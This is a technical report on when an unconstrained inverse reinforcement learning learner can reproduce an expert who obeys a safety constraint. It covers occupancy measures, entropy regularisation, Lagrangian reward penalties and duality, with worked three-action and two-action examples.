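# Realizability of expert policies under safety constraints in inverse reinforcement learning

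## The problem: an expert who obeys a safety constraint the learner does not have

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Engineers use it for tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify, such as driving in traffic or guiding a robot arm. They collect demonstrations, recover a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, and train a machine to maximise that reward in the hope that it will act as the expert did.

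Standard IRL attributes everything the expert does to the reward, but real experts also obey constraints. A driver merging onto a highway wants to get in quickly but keeps some distance from the other cars, and the right distance depends on speed, traffic and weather. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) uses this case to explain that such constraints are hard to write down because they change with the context and depend partly on the expert's own experience. A learner that watches the merges sees the combined effect of the driver's goal and the constraint. If it doesn't represent the constraint separately, the reward has to account for both.

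An expert's policy is *realizable* for a learner if at least one reward available to the learner makes that policy optimal for it. When the learner lacks the expert's safety constraint, such a reward sometimes exists and sometimes does not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran IRL with and without the expert's safety constraints in a small gridworld. Without the constraints, the final policy error was large, meaning that the learned action probabilities stayed far from the expert's. They expect non-realizability to be the cause.

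### Rewards, costs and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated choice. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state drawn from the transition distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

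A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a safety cost $\Psi(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and a threshold $b$. The agent maximises reward only among policies whose expected discounted cost is at most $b$. Since the constraint bounds an expectation, a policy may incur a cost well above $b$ on rare runs. Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint. It becomes a hard constraint when $b$ equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which most papers set to zero, because every run must then keep to that minimum. If the expert's policy meets the constraint with equality, the constraint is *active*. An inactive constraint does not affect the expert's behaviour, so an unconstrained learner (one that optimises an inferred reward and has no safety constraint) loses nothing by lacking it.

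Most of the theory becomes simpler once one stops looking at policies and looks at how often a policy does what. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081, and the weights over all steps add up to 1. An agent that takes a risky action only at the first step therefore has an occupancy of 0.1 on that action. Up to the constant factor $1-\gamma$, the expected discounted reward is $r^{\top}\mu$, the sum of $r(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, and the expected discounted cost is $\Psi^{\top}\mu$. Both are linear in $\mu$.

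A table of shares is an occupancy measure only if the time spent in each state matches the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of occupancy measures and $\mathcal{F}$ for the subset that also satisfies $\Psi^{\top}\mu \le b$. A learner with the constraint chooses from $\mathcal{F}$, while a learner without it chooses from $\mathcal{M}$, and nearly everything below depends on this difference. An occupancy measure determines the policy $\pi(a\mid s) = \mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$, except in states the policy never visits, where the denominator is zero and the action probabilities are arbitrary. Working with $\mu$ helps because the CMDP is in general non-convex in $\pi$ but convex in $\mu$.

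### Entropy regularisation

An ordinary MDP often has many optimal policies, and at least one of them is deterministic. Both facts are awkward for anyone who wants to explain a real expert, who varies and makes small mistakes. The usual remedy is entropy regularisation, a bonus for random action. In each state the agent earns, on top of the reward, $\beta$ times the entropy of its action probabilities,

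$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

which is zero when one action has probability 1 and largest when all actions are equally likely. Without a safety constraint, the optimal policy then has the softmax form

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(q^*(s,a)/\beta)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(q^*(s,a')/\beta)},$$

where $q^*(s,a)$ is what the agent can expect to collect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts optimally from then on. If one action is worth 2 more than another, the agent takes it about 7.4 times as often at $\beta = 1$ and about 55 times as often at $\beta = 0.5$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy approaches the ordinary deterministic optimum.

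As a result, every action has a positive probability, and the optimal policy is unique. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives uniqueness for any strongly convex regulariser of the policy, not only entropy, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to occupancy measures and to problems with constraints.

### An example with one decision and three actions

The following example is original to this report. An agent makes a single decision. It can stay where it is for a reward of 0, reach a goal by an unsafe shortcut for a reward of 2, or reach the same goal by a long safe path, also for a reward of 2. The entropy weight $\beta$ is 1. The shortcut has a safety cost of 1, and the other two actions have a safety cost of 0. The threshold is 0.1, so the expert may take the shortcut at most 10% of the time. Because there is only one state, the occupancy measure and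 the policy are the same three probabilities.

Suppose first that there is no constraint. The softmax weights are $e^0 = 1$ for staying and $e^2 \approx 7.389$ for each of the two routes to the goal, which sum to 15.778. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 0.063 for staying and 0.468 for each route. Because the long path and the shortcut have equal weight, the agent takes the shortcut almost half the time.

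That is far above 10%. The regularised objective is strictly concave, so when its peak lies outside the permitted region, the best permitted policy lies on the boundary. The constraint is therefore active, and the expert takes the shortcut exactly 10% of the time. It splits the remaining 90% between staying and the long path. Neither has a safety cost, so the constraint does not change their ratio, which is still 1 to 7.389. The expert stays with probability $0.9/8.389 = 0.107$ and takes the long path with probability 0.793.

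| Action | Reward | Safety cost | Expert's policy | Optimal policy for the same reward, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.063 |
| Unsafe shortcut | 2 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.468 |
| Long safe path | 2 | 0 | 0.793 | 0.468 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have a similar example with only two actions, worth 0 and 2, where the expert may take the better one at most three quarters of the time and does exactly that. An unconstrained learner can reproduce the expert's policy by giving the better action a reward of 1.10 instead of 2, which makes it three times as likely as the other, since $e^{1.10}\approx 3$. With the third action above, some learners can no longer match the expert by adjusting the reward. The expert treats two equally rewarding routes very differently, and a learner whose rewards depend only on reaching the goal cannot distinguish them.

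### Inferring a reward

IRL looks for a reward that explains the expert's occupancy measure $\mu^E$, which in practice is estimated from a finite set of demonstrations. It chooses the reward from a set of candidate functions called the *reward class* $\mathcal{R}$. This class might contain every function of state and action, or only weighted sums of a few hand-picked features.

The basic inverse reinforcement learning task, finding a reward for which the expert is optimal, usually has too many solutions. Adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Under the given dynamics, so does potential shaping, which adds a function of the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted value of the same function at the next state. Without regularisation, a reward of zero everywhere is also a solution because it makes every policy optimal, but it contains no information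 about the task.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write constrained IRL as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{F}}\;\; r^{\top}(\mu-\mu^{E}) - f(\mu),$$

where $f$ is the regulariser, here minus $\beta$ times the average entropy. It reads best from the inside out. Fix a reward $r$. The inner maximisation finds the most that any permitted behaviour could earn under $r$, entropy bonus included, and subtracts what the expert earns in reward. The expert's own entropy bonus is missing from the formula, but it does not depend on $r$, so it has no influence on the choice of reward. Once one puts it back, the quantity is the expert's suboptimality under $r$: how far the expert falls short of the best available behaviour. The outer minimisation then picks the reward that makes this shortfall smallest. For an unconstrained learner the only change is to write $\mathcal{M}$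 in place of $\mathcal{F}$.

For an expert who obeys the constraint, the shortfall is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal. In the example, the expert earns 1.785 in reward and 0.654 in entropy bonus under the true reward, for a total of 2.439. No policy that satisfies the constraint does better, so the shortfall is zero. Without the constraint, the policy in the last column of the table reaches 2.759 under the same reward. The expert then falls about 0.32 short, only because the comparison includes behaviour that the expert was not free to choose.

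The realizability assumption, Assumption 4.1 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, requires that $\mu^E$ solve the regularised problem over $\mathcal{F}$ for some reward $r^E\in\mathcal{R}$, so that the expert is optimal for a reward in the class. When the assumption holds, the rewards that solve the min-max problem are exactly those in $\mathcal{R}$ for which the expert is optimal. When it fails, the min-max problem can still have a solution, which is the reward under which the expert is *least suboptimal*. A program that solves the problem therefore returns a reward in either case. The signs that the assumption has failed are a smallest shortfall above zero and a trained policy that does not match the expert's.

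*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives that leftover reward a more concrete meaning. It studies entropy-regularised IRL without safety constraints and over a finite number of steps. It shows that minimising the expert's shortfall is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's distribution over trajectories to the learner's, because the two quantities differ only by the factor $\beta$. This divergence measures how poorly the learner's distribution predicts trajectories drawn from the expert's. In the example $\beta$ is 1, and the KL divergence from the expert's column to the last column is indeed 0.32. So when realizability fails, IRL with unlimited data returns the closest imitation of the expert that the reward class can produce, where closeness is measured by KL divergence and does not depend on safety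 cost.

### Three questions under one word

Papers on imitation learning use "realizable" for different properties, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another. Three of these properties matter here.

The expert's policy is *representable* if it lies in the learner's policy class, the set of policies that the learner can carry out. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, call this "expert realizability", and *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) formally assumes it under the same name. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) drops the assumption for part of its analysis because experts often use richer representations than the learner has. Representability does not depend on the reward. A robot that lacks a human's sense of touch, for example, may be unable to represent a human's policy whatever the reward. In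 the three-action example, the learner may choose any three probabilities that add up to 1, so the expert's policy is representable.

Realizability (Assumption 4.1) concerns the reward class. Each reward in the class has an optimal policy, and together these policies form a policy class, usually much smaller than the set of policies the learner could carry out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use this correspondence to translate between reward-based and policy-based imitation, and they call a problem "well-specified" if the class in use, of policies or of rewards, can reproduce the expert's distribution over trajectories. Suppose the rewards give 0 for staying and the same amount $w$ for both routes. As $w$ varies, an unconstrained learner's policy traces a single curve through the space of possible policies, and every point on the curve has equal probabilities for the shortcut and the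 long path. The expert's policy is not on this curve, so no reward in this class produces it, even though the learner could carry it out.

An expert's policy is uniquely realizable if some reward makes it the only optimal policy. If a reward makes other policies optimal too, training on it can return any of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, without regularisation, an ordinary reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and every policy that uses only those actions is optimal, in whatever proportions it mixes them. No reward therefore makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. However, for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a reward that makes it the only optimal policy.

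This matters for safety. If $\beta = 0$ in the example, the expert's policy is optimal without the constraint only for rewards that are equal across all three actions, because the expert uses all three. Always taking the shortcut is also optimal under such a reward, so the learner may act unsafely on every run even though the expert is literally realizable. Entropy regularisation prevents this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with a strictly convex regulariser, optimising any reward that solves a realizable problem returns exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Realizability and unique realizability are then equivalent, which is why the example has $\beta = 1$.

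Whether the learned reward is the expert's true reward is a separate question. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a post summarising a paper of the same name, distinguishes the two. It describes the expert by a map $g$ from rewards to policies, and the learner's assumption about the expert by another map $f$. It requires that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, so that the learner never sees behaviour its model rules out. It also requires that whenever $f$ and $g$ give the same policy, the two rewards behind it are equivalent. In the present setting, $g$ includes a safety constraint and $f$ does not. Realizability is close to the first requirement, though it concerns only one expert and one reward class. It does not imply the second, so a learner can copy an expert perfectly from a reward the expert never had.

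### The same reward class can pass and fail

Assumption 4.1 refers to $\mathcal{F}$, the behaviour that the constraint permits. Replacing $\mathcal{F}$ with $\mathcal{M}$ gives a different assumption about the same expert and rewards. For example, when the reward class gives $w$ for reaching the goal, a learner that has the 10% limit can solve the constrained problem with $w = 2$ and arrive at 0.107, 0.100 and 0.793, but a learner without the limit fails at every $w$. With the same expert and demonstrations, the reward class is rich enough for one learner but not the other, so any claim that it is rich enough must specify what information the learner has about the constraint.

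More data will not make the expert's policy realizable. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues divide the gap between expert and learner into optimisation error, finite-sample error and misspecification error, and note that neither a better algorithm nor more computation reduces misspecification error. Their argument concerns the policy class, but it also applies to a reward class that lacks a suitable reward. The unconstrained learner in the example can know the expert's three probabilities to ten decimal places and still take the two routes equally often.

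Whether the class passes also depends on the threshold. If the expert had been allowed to take the shortcut up to half the time, it would have taken it 46.8% of the time, so the constraint would have been inactive and the same class would have passed for both learners.

The problem setup partly determines what the learner knows about the constraint. Constrained IRL, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define it, gives the learner the constraint and infers the reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead takes the reward as known and infers the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) similarly contrasts inverse constraint learning with ordinary IRL, which recovers a reward assuming that the expert had no constraint. A related method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations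 in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also assumes that rewards are observed and costs are not, but it tries to identify safe states without reconstructing the constraint. Liu and colleagues explain that methods fix either the reward or the constraint because many combinations of the two can account for the same demonstrations. An unconstrained learner is at one extreme, attributing the demonstrations entirely to the reward.

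Someone who has to decide whether such a learner will do can take the questions in the following order.

1. Does any reward at all make the expert's policy optimal without the constraint? The natural candidate is the penalised reward, the expert's reward minus a multiple of the safety cost.
2. If one exists, does the reward class in use contain it, or another reward with the same effect?
3. If the class does not, how far does the learner's policy end up from the expert's, and how much extra safety cost does it incur?
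4. Can the learner's policy class express the expert's policy in the first place? If it cannot, no reward will close the gap.
5. Which remedy suits the failure: a richer reward, a constraint that someone supplies, or one inferred from the demonstrations?
6. Does behaviour that matches the expert in training stay safe when the dynamics or the permitted level of risk change?

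## When a reward penalty can replace the constraint

A safety constraint limits how often the expert may act unsafely, while a penalty subtracts from the reward for each unsafe act. If the penalty is the right size, an unconstrained learner that maximises the expert's reward minus the penalty reproduces the expert's policy. Whether such a penalty exists depends on whether the expert's problem includes regularisation, and on whether the constraint limits an action or forbids it.

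### From the constraint to the penalised reward

The expert chooses an occupancy measure from $\mathcal{M}$ that solves

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\; r^{\top}\mu - f(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Psi^{\top}\mu\le b.$$

The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective. It charges an amount $\xi\ge 0$, the multiplier, for each unit of expected cost above the limit and refunds the same amount for each unit below it:

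$$L(\mu,\xi) = r^{\top}\mu - f(\mu) + \xi\,(b-\Psi^{\top}\mu).$$

Suppose an opponent sees the agent's choice of $\mu$ and then picks $\xi$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If $\mu$ satisfies the constraint, the bracket is zero or positive, so the opponent can do no better than $\xi=0$, and $L$ equals the original objective. If $\mu$ violates the constraint, the bracket is negative, and the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\xi$. The agent therefore has to satisfy the constraint, and its best choice is the solution of the original problem.

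Now let the opponent move first. Regrouping the terms gives

$$L(\mu,\xi) = (r-\xi\Psi)^{\top}\mu - f(\mu) + \xi b.$$

For a fixed $\xi$, the last term is constant, so maximising $L$ is an ordinary unconstrained MDP with the penalised reward $r-\xi\Psi$. We write $g(\xi)$ for the largest value of $L$ that the agent can reach for this $\xi$. This value is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, the most the expert can achieve, because the agent could still choose the expert's $\mu^E$, for which the bracket is not negative. The dual problem is to find the lowest such bound over $\xi$, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the constrained optimum.

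The three-action example has an explicit formula. In a single decision with entropy weight 1, the best attainable value is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated rewards, so

$$g(\xi)=\ln\!\left(1+e^{2-\xi}+e^{2}\right)+0.1\,\xi.$$

| Multiplier $\xi$ | Share of the shortcut | $g(\xi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.8% | 2.759 |
| 1 | 24.5% | 2.508 |
| 2.07 | 10.0% | 2.439 |
| 3 | 4.2% | 2.470 |

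The slope of $g$ is the limit minus the share of the shortcut. The bound therefore falls while the agent takes the shortcut more often than the limit allows, and rises once the agent takes it less often. It is lowest at $\xi^*\approx 2.07$, where the share is exactly 10%. The bound there is 2.439, equal to what the expert earns under the constraint, so the duality gap is zero.

Proposition 3.4 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour is the general result. If Slater's condition holds and the regulariser is strictly convex, a multiplier $\xi^*\ge 0$ exists for which

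$$\underset{\mu\in\mathcal{F}}{\arg\max}\;\; r^{\top}\mu-f(\mu)\;\;=\;\;\underset{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}{\arg\max}\;\;(r-\xi^*\Psi)^{\top}\mu-f(\mu).$$

The left side describes the constrained expert, and the right side describes an unconstrained agent that maximises the penalised reward. With several constraints, the penalised reward is the original reward minus the sum of the safety costs, each weighted by its own multiplier.

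The proof is short. Slater's condition ensures that the gap is zero and that some finite $\xi^*$ attains the lowest bound. This gives the chain

$$r^{\top}\mu^{E}-f(\mu^{E})\;\le\; L(\mu^{E},\xi^*)\;\le\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}L(\mu,\xi^*)\;=\;g(\xi^*).$$

When the gap is zero, the two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so all the terms in between are equal too. Equality on the left means that $\xi^*(b-\Psi^{\top}\mu^E)=0$, so the multiplier can be positive only if the constraint is active. Equality in the middle means that $\mu^E$ is optimal for the penalised reward without any constraint. By strict convexity, this optimum is unique.

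In the example, the penalty lowers the shortcut's reward from 2 to about $-0.07$ and leaves the other two rewards unchanged. The softmax weights are then 1 for staying, 0.932 for the shortcut and 7.389 for the long path. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.107, 0.100 and 0.793, which match the expert's policy to three decimal places. With the inactive limit of 50%, the multiplier would be zero, so the penalised reward would be the expert's own reward.

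The multiplier also measures how quickly the expert's best attainable value rises as the limit is relaxed. Raising the limit from 10% to 11% would raise that value by about 0.02, roughly 2.07 times the extra percentage point.

An unconstrained learner does not need to know $\xi^*$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recall from earlier work that, with entropy regularisation, a policy $\pi$ is the unconstrained optimum if and only if the reward is $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$ or a potential-shaped version of it. The logarithms of the expert's three probabilities are $-2.23$, $-2.30$ and $-0.23$. Adding 2.23 to each gives 0, $-0.07$ and 2, which is the penalised reward. Up to potential shaping, this is therefore the only reward that makes the expert optimal without the constraint, and IRL can recover it from the demonstrations if the reward class contains it or a shaped version of it.

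### What Slater's condition requires

Slater's condition usually requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. The expert in the example could take the long path every time, at a cost of 0, so the condition holds. Without such a policy, the multiplier may have to be infinite.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition is that $\mathcal{F}$ has a non-empty relative interior, meaning its interior within the smallest flat space that contains it. Taken literally, this is too weak, because every non-empty convex set meets it. That includes the set left when a rule bans the shortcut completely, for which no finite multiplier exists under entropy regularisation. A footnote in the paper gives a condition that works, requiring some permitted occupancy measure to lie in the relative interior of the regulariser's domain. For entropy, this means that some permitted policy gives every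 state-action pair positive occupancy. The paper's proofs rely on such a policy.

This condition is easy to satisfy when some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. If the agent can reach every state, mixing a little random action into that policy gives every state-action pair a positive share, and a small enough mixture keeps the cost below the limit. A limit of 10%, 1% or 0.001% on the shortcut satisfies the condition, but a limit of exactly zero does not.

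### Two actions, with and without entropy

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Example 4.4 shows that strict convexity is needed even in a problem with two actions. The good action has a reward of 2 and the poor action has a reward of 0, with a limit of three quarters on the good action.

With entropy weight 1, the expert would take the good action 88% of the time without the constraint, so it takes it 75% of the time, the most the constraint allows. To reproduce this share, the penalised reward must be $\ln 3\approx 1.10$, which makes the multiplier $\xi^*=2-\ln 3\approx 0.90$. If the good action were worth 5 instead of 2, the expert would still take it 75% of the time, the multiplier would be 3.90, and the penalised reward would again be 1.10. The demonstrations therefore determine the reward minus the multiplier, but not the two values separately. An unconstrained learner needs only this difference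 to copy the expert.

Without entropy, the expert's best policy is again to take the good action 75% of the time, for an average reward of 1.5. The Lagrangian is $(2-\xi)\,\mu(\text{good})+0.75\,\xi$, and its maximum over all policies is

$$g(\xi)=\begin{cases}2-\xi/4 & \text{if } \xi\le 2,\\ 3\xi/4 & \text{if } \xi>2.\end{cases}$$

The function $g$ is lowest at $\xi^*=2$, where $g=1.5$. The gap is zero, as it was with entropy. But the penalised reward of the good action is now $2-2=0$, the same as that of the poor action, so every policy is optimal. This includes the expert's mixture of 25% and 75%, but also a policy that always takes the good action and breaks the limit.

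No other multiplier helps. At $\xi=1.99$ the agent always takes the good action, and at $\xi=2.01$ it never does. At exactly $\xi=2$, the reward does not determine the proportions. In general, without strict convexity, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show only that the constrained optima are among the optima of the penalised reward, which may have others. The expert is then realizable without the constraint, but not uniquely.

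Their counterexample in Appendix B.4 has the same structure, with rewards of 0 and 1. The multiplier is 1, so both penalised rewards are 0 and every policy is optimal under them. The appendix mistakenly gives the dual optimum as 1/2, but this does not affect its conclusion. Its formula for the dual function gives 3/4 at $\xi=1$, which equals the constrained optimum.

The multiplier is the slope of the best attainable value as a function of the limit. Without entropy, an expert who may take the good action with probability at most $b$ earns $2b$. The slope is 2 whether the limit is 10% or 75%, so both experts have the same penalised reward. With entropy, the slope is $2-\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$ wherever the limit binds, so each binding limit has a different multiplier.

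Proposition 3.4 holds for any positive entropy weight, but when the weight is small, the result is very sensitive to errors in the penalty. Suppose the penalty is off by 0.05 in either direction. At $\beta=1$, the agent takes the good action 74% or 76% of the time instead of 75%. At $\beta=0.01$, the same error moves the share to 99.8% if the penalty is too small and to 2% if it is too large. An expert who is nearly deterministic apart from the effect of the constraint is therefore realizable in theory, but the learner needs a very precise reward estimate to benefit from this.

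### Why constrained optima mix actions

Without entropy, a reward penalty cannot replace the constraint in the two-action problem, because the expert has to mix two actions and an ordinary reward never requires mixing. This is typical of constrained problems. Without regularisation, reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective reaches its maximum at some corner, so an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimum.

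A safety limit cuts this solid, creating new corners where the cut crosses an edge. The constrained optimum is often one of these new corners. An edge joins two deterministic policies that differ in a single state, so a point partway along it mixes two actions in that state. With two actions, $\mathcal{M}$ is a line segment from "always poor" to "always good", and the limit cuts it at the three-quarter mark.

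As the picture suggests, each constraint adds at most one mixture under fairly general conditions. For discounted problems, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives a similar bound from theorems that Altman published in 1999: some optimal policy uses no more random actions than there are constraints. A robot with one safety limit and thousands of states may therefore act deterministically in almost all of them, but the solution to the unregularised problem can still depend on the one state where it randomises.

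The optimal mixture also depends on where the agent starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on whether a single reward can replace several, gives an example with a left and a right state. On the left, the agent can stay, which adds nothing to either of two scores, or move right, which adds 1 to the first score and $-1$ to the second. On the right, it can only stay, which adds 1 to both. The agent maximises the first score while keeping the second from falling below zero on average, and only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5 on average, while the best permitted deterministic policy always stays and earns 0.25. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 1/3. The multiplier is 1 in both cases, which makes staying and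 moving equally good under the penalised reward, so maximising that reward does not determine how often the agent should stay.

Requiring deterministic policies would avoid the difficulty and make the policies easier to explain and audit, but the post points out that the loss in value can be large. It also shows that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for all large problems. If the agent may randomise, the same check is a linear program.

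*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) discusses a theorem under which deterministic policies suffice for a class of problems with several criteria and an atomless state space, meaning that no single state has positive probability. Roughly speaking, the policy can use small differences between states in place of random choices. The gridworlds and three-action examples used in the theory of constrained IRL have finitely many states, so the theorem does not help there.

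### Equal values, different policies

This difficulty can seem to contradict a published result. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. The proof uses the fact that any mixture of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. Mixing the best behaviours for two different limits therefore gives behaviour that is permitted under a limit in between, so the best attainable value is a concave function of the limit. Together with Slater's condition, this concavity makes the duality gap zero. The paper concludes that the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent.

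Two years later the same four authors published a problem for which no penalty works. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), an agent monitors two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, from a base $R_0$. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can only stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and its objective is to maximize its time at the base. If it always chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, and no policy that satisfies the constraints does better.

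Suppose we replace the two requirements with rewards $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for time spent in the regions, and give the base a reward of 1. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time, and at least one region gets too little time. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and above $\lambda_2$, the agent stays in $R_1$ forever, and the same holds for $R_2$ with the weights swapped. If both weights are exactly 1, every place earns the same reward and all policies are optimal. A shorter argument covers every choice of weights. Each weighted reward has a deterministic optimal policy. A deterministic policy that starts at the base always leaves it for the same region and never visits the other, so the desired policy is never the only optimum.

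Yet the duality gap is zero here as well. With both weights at 1, the Lagrangian equals $1-\tfrac13-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$ under any policy, and the constrained optimum is also $\tfrac13$, the fraction of time spent at the base. The counterexample is consistent with the 2019 theorem, which is about the optimal value and not the policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every constrained optimum is also an optimum of the penalised problem, the same inclusion as above, but in their example every policy is an optimum of the penalised problem. The word "equivalent" in the earlier paper is therefore accurate only for optimal values. An IRL practitioner who relies on it for policies may get a learner that maximises the penalised reward but spends all its time in one region.

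The monitoring problem uses long-run averages instead of discounted totals, but this doesn't cause the failure, since the two-action problem fails in the same way with a single step. The averages do affect how much mixing is needed. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that $K$ constraints never require mixing in more than $K$ states if every deterministic policy eventually keeps the agent in one connected group of states. A policy that stays put in both regions violates this assumption, and the monitoring agent has to mix in all three places although it has only two constraints.

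The same failure occurs in training. A common method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers, raising a multiplier when the agent falls short of a requirement and lowering it when the agent exceeds it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran this method on the monitoring problem for 400,000 rollouts. The policy kept switching between staying in a region and leaving it. The time shares were right on average over the whole run, but no single policy had them, so deploying the latest policy when training stopped would give the wrong time shares. They solve this by letting the agent track the multipliers while it acts, which amounts to adding memory to the state.

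They argue that such cases are common, because constrained problems often have only randomised optima while penalised problems always have a deterministic one. This is a good argument against unregularised penalties, but it does not apply to Proposition 3.4, because with an entropy bonus the penalised problem has a single optimum, which mixes actions in every state. Whether a penalty can replace a soft constraint therefore depends heavily on whether the expert model is regularised.

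The zero duality gap result assumes that the transition probabilities are known. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval and the agent has to prepare for the worst case. The gap shrinks to zero when the interval shrinks to a point. For an expert who plans for the worst case in this way, the best penalised problem and the constrained problem can differ even in their optimal values.

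### When the constraint forbids an action

So far the constraint has been soft, but many safety rules are hard, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a certain area.

Under entropy regularisation, no finite penalty reproduces a hard constraint, because the softmax formula gives every action a positive probability. Solving for the multiplier at which the agent takes the shortcut with probability $b$ gives

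$$\xi^*(b)=2-\ln\!\left(\frac{8.389\,b}{1-b}\right).$$

| Limit on the shortcut | Multiplier | Penalised reward of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.07 | −0.07 |
| 1% | 4.47 | −2.47 |
| 0.1% | 6.78 | −4.78 |
| 0 | none | none |

Each tenfold tightening of the limit adds about 2.3 to the penalty, and a limit of zero would need an infinite penalty. With $b=0$, the dual function is $\ln(8.389+e^{2-\xi})$, which keeps falling towards 2.127 as $\xi$ grows. The expert attains that value under the ban, so the duality gap is still zero, but the dual function does not reach it at any finite multiplier. Slater's condition has to exclude this case.

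The required penalty grows slowly enough that the failure may be tolerable in practice. A penalty of 10 reduces the shortcut to about 0.004% of decisions, so a learner that makes 100,000 decisions would still take it about four times. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens on the shortcut. A smaller entropy weight also lowers the required penalty. Holding the shortcut to 0.1% of decisions takes a penalty of 6.78 at $\beta=1$ but only 0.69 at $\beta=0.1$.

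Without regularisation, hard constraints are the easier kind to replace with a penalty. If a hard constraint bans the good action in the two-action problem, any penalty above 2, however large, makes the poor action the only optimum. In the three-action example, any positive penalty is enough, because the long path earns as much as the shortcut. The penalty does not have to equal a single critical value, because a hard constraint does not require the agent to mix actions.

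Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general version for systems with deterministic dynamics. They define a set of failure states that the system must never enter. Avoiding these states one step at a time is not enough, since a car going too fast may be bound to crash before it has hit anything. They therefore work with the viability kernel, the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. From any starting state in this set, if the penalty on failure is above some finite threshold, every optimal controller is safe and also optimal for the original constrained task. In their analysis, the constrained problem is essentially an ordinary MDP confined to the viability kernel, so it has a deterministic optimum and the argument about mixing does not apply.

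How large the penalty must be depends on the rewards, the dynamics and the discount factor. Suppose a move earns an extra reward of 2 now but makes failure inevitable ten steps later. With $\gamma=0.9$, discounting shrinks the penalty to 35% of its size, so it has to exceed 5.7 to outweigh the gain. Massiani and colleagues warn that one often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that a very large one can hinder exploration or make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although in theory any larger one is just as good.

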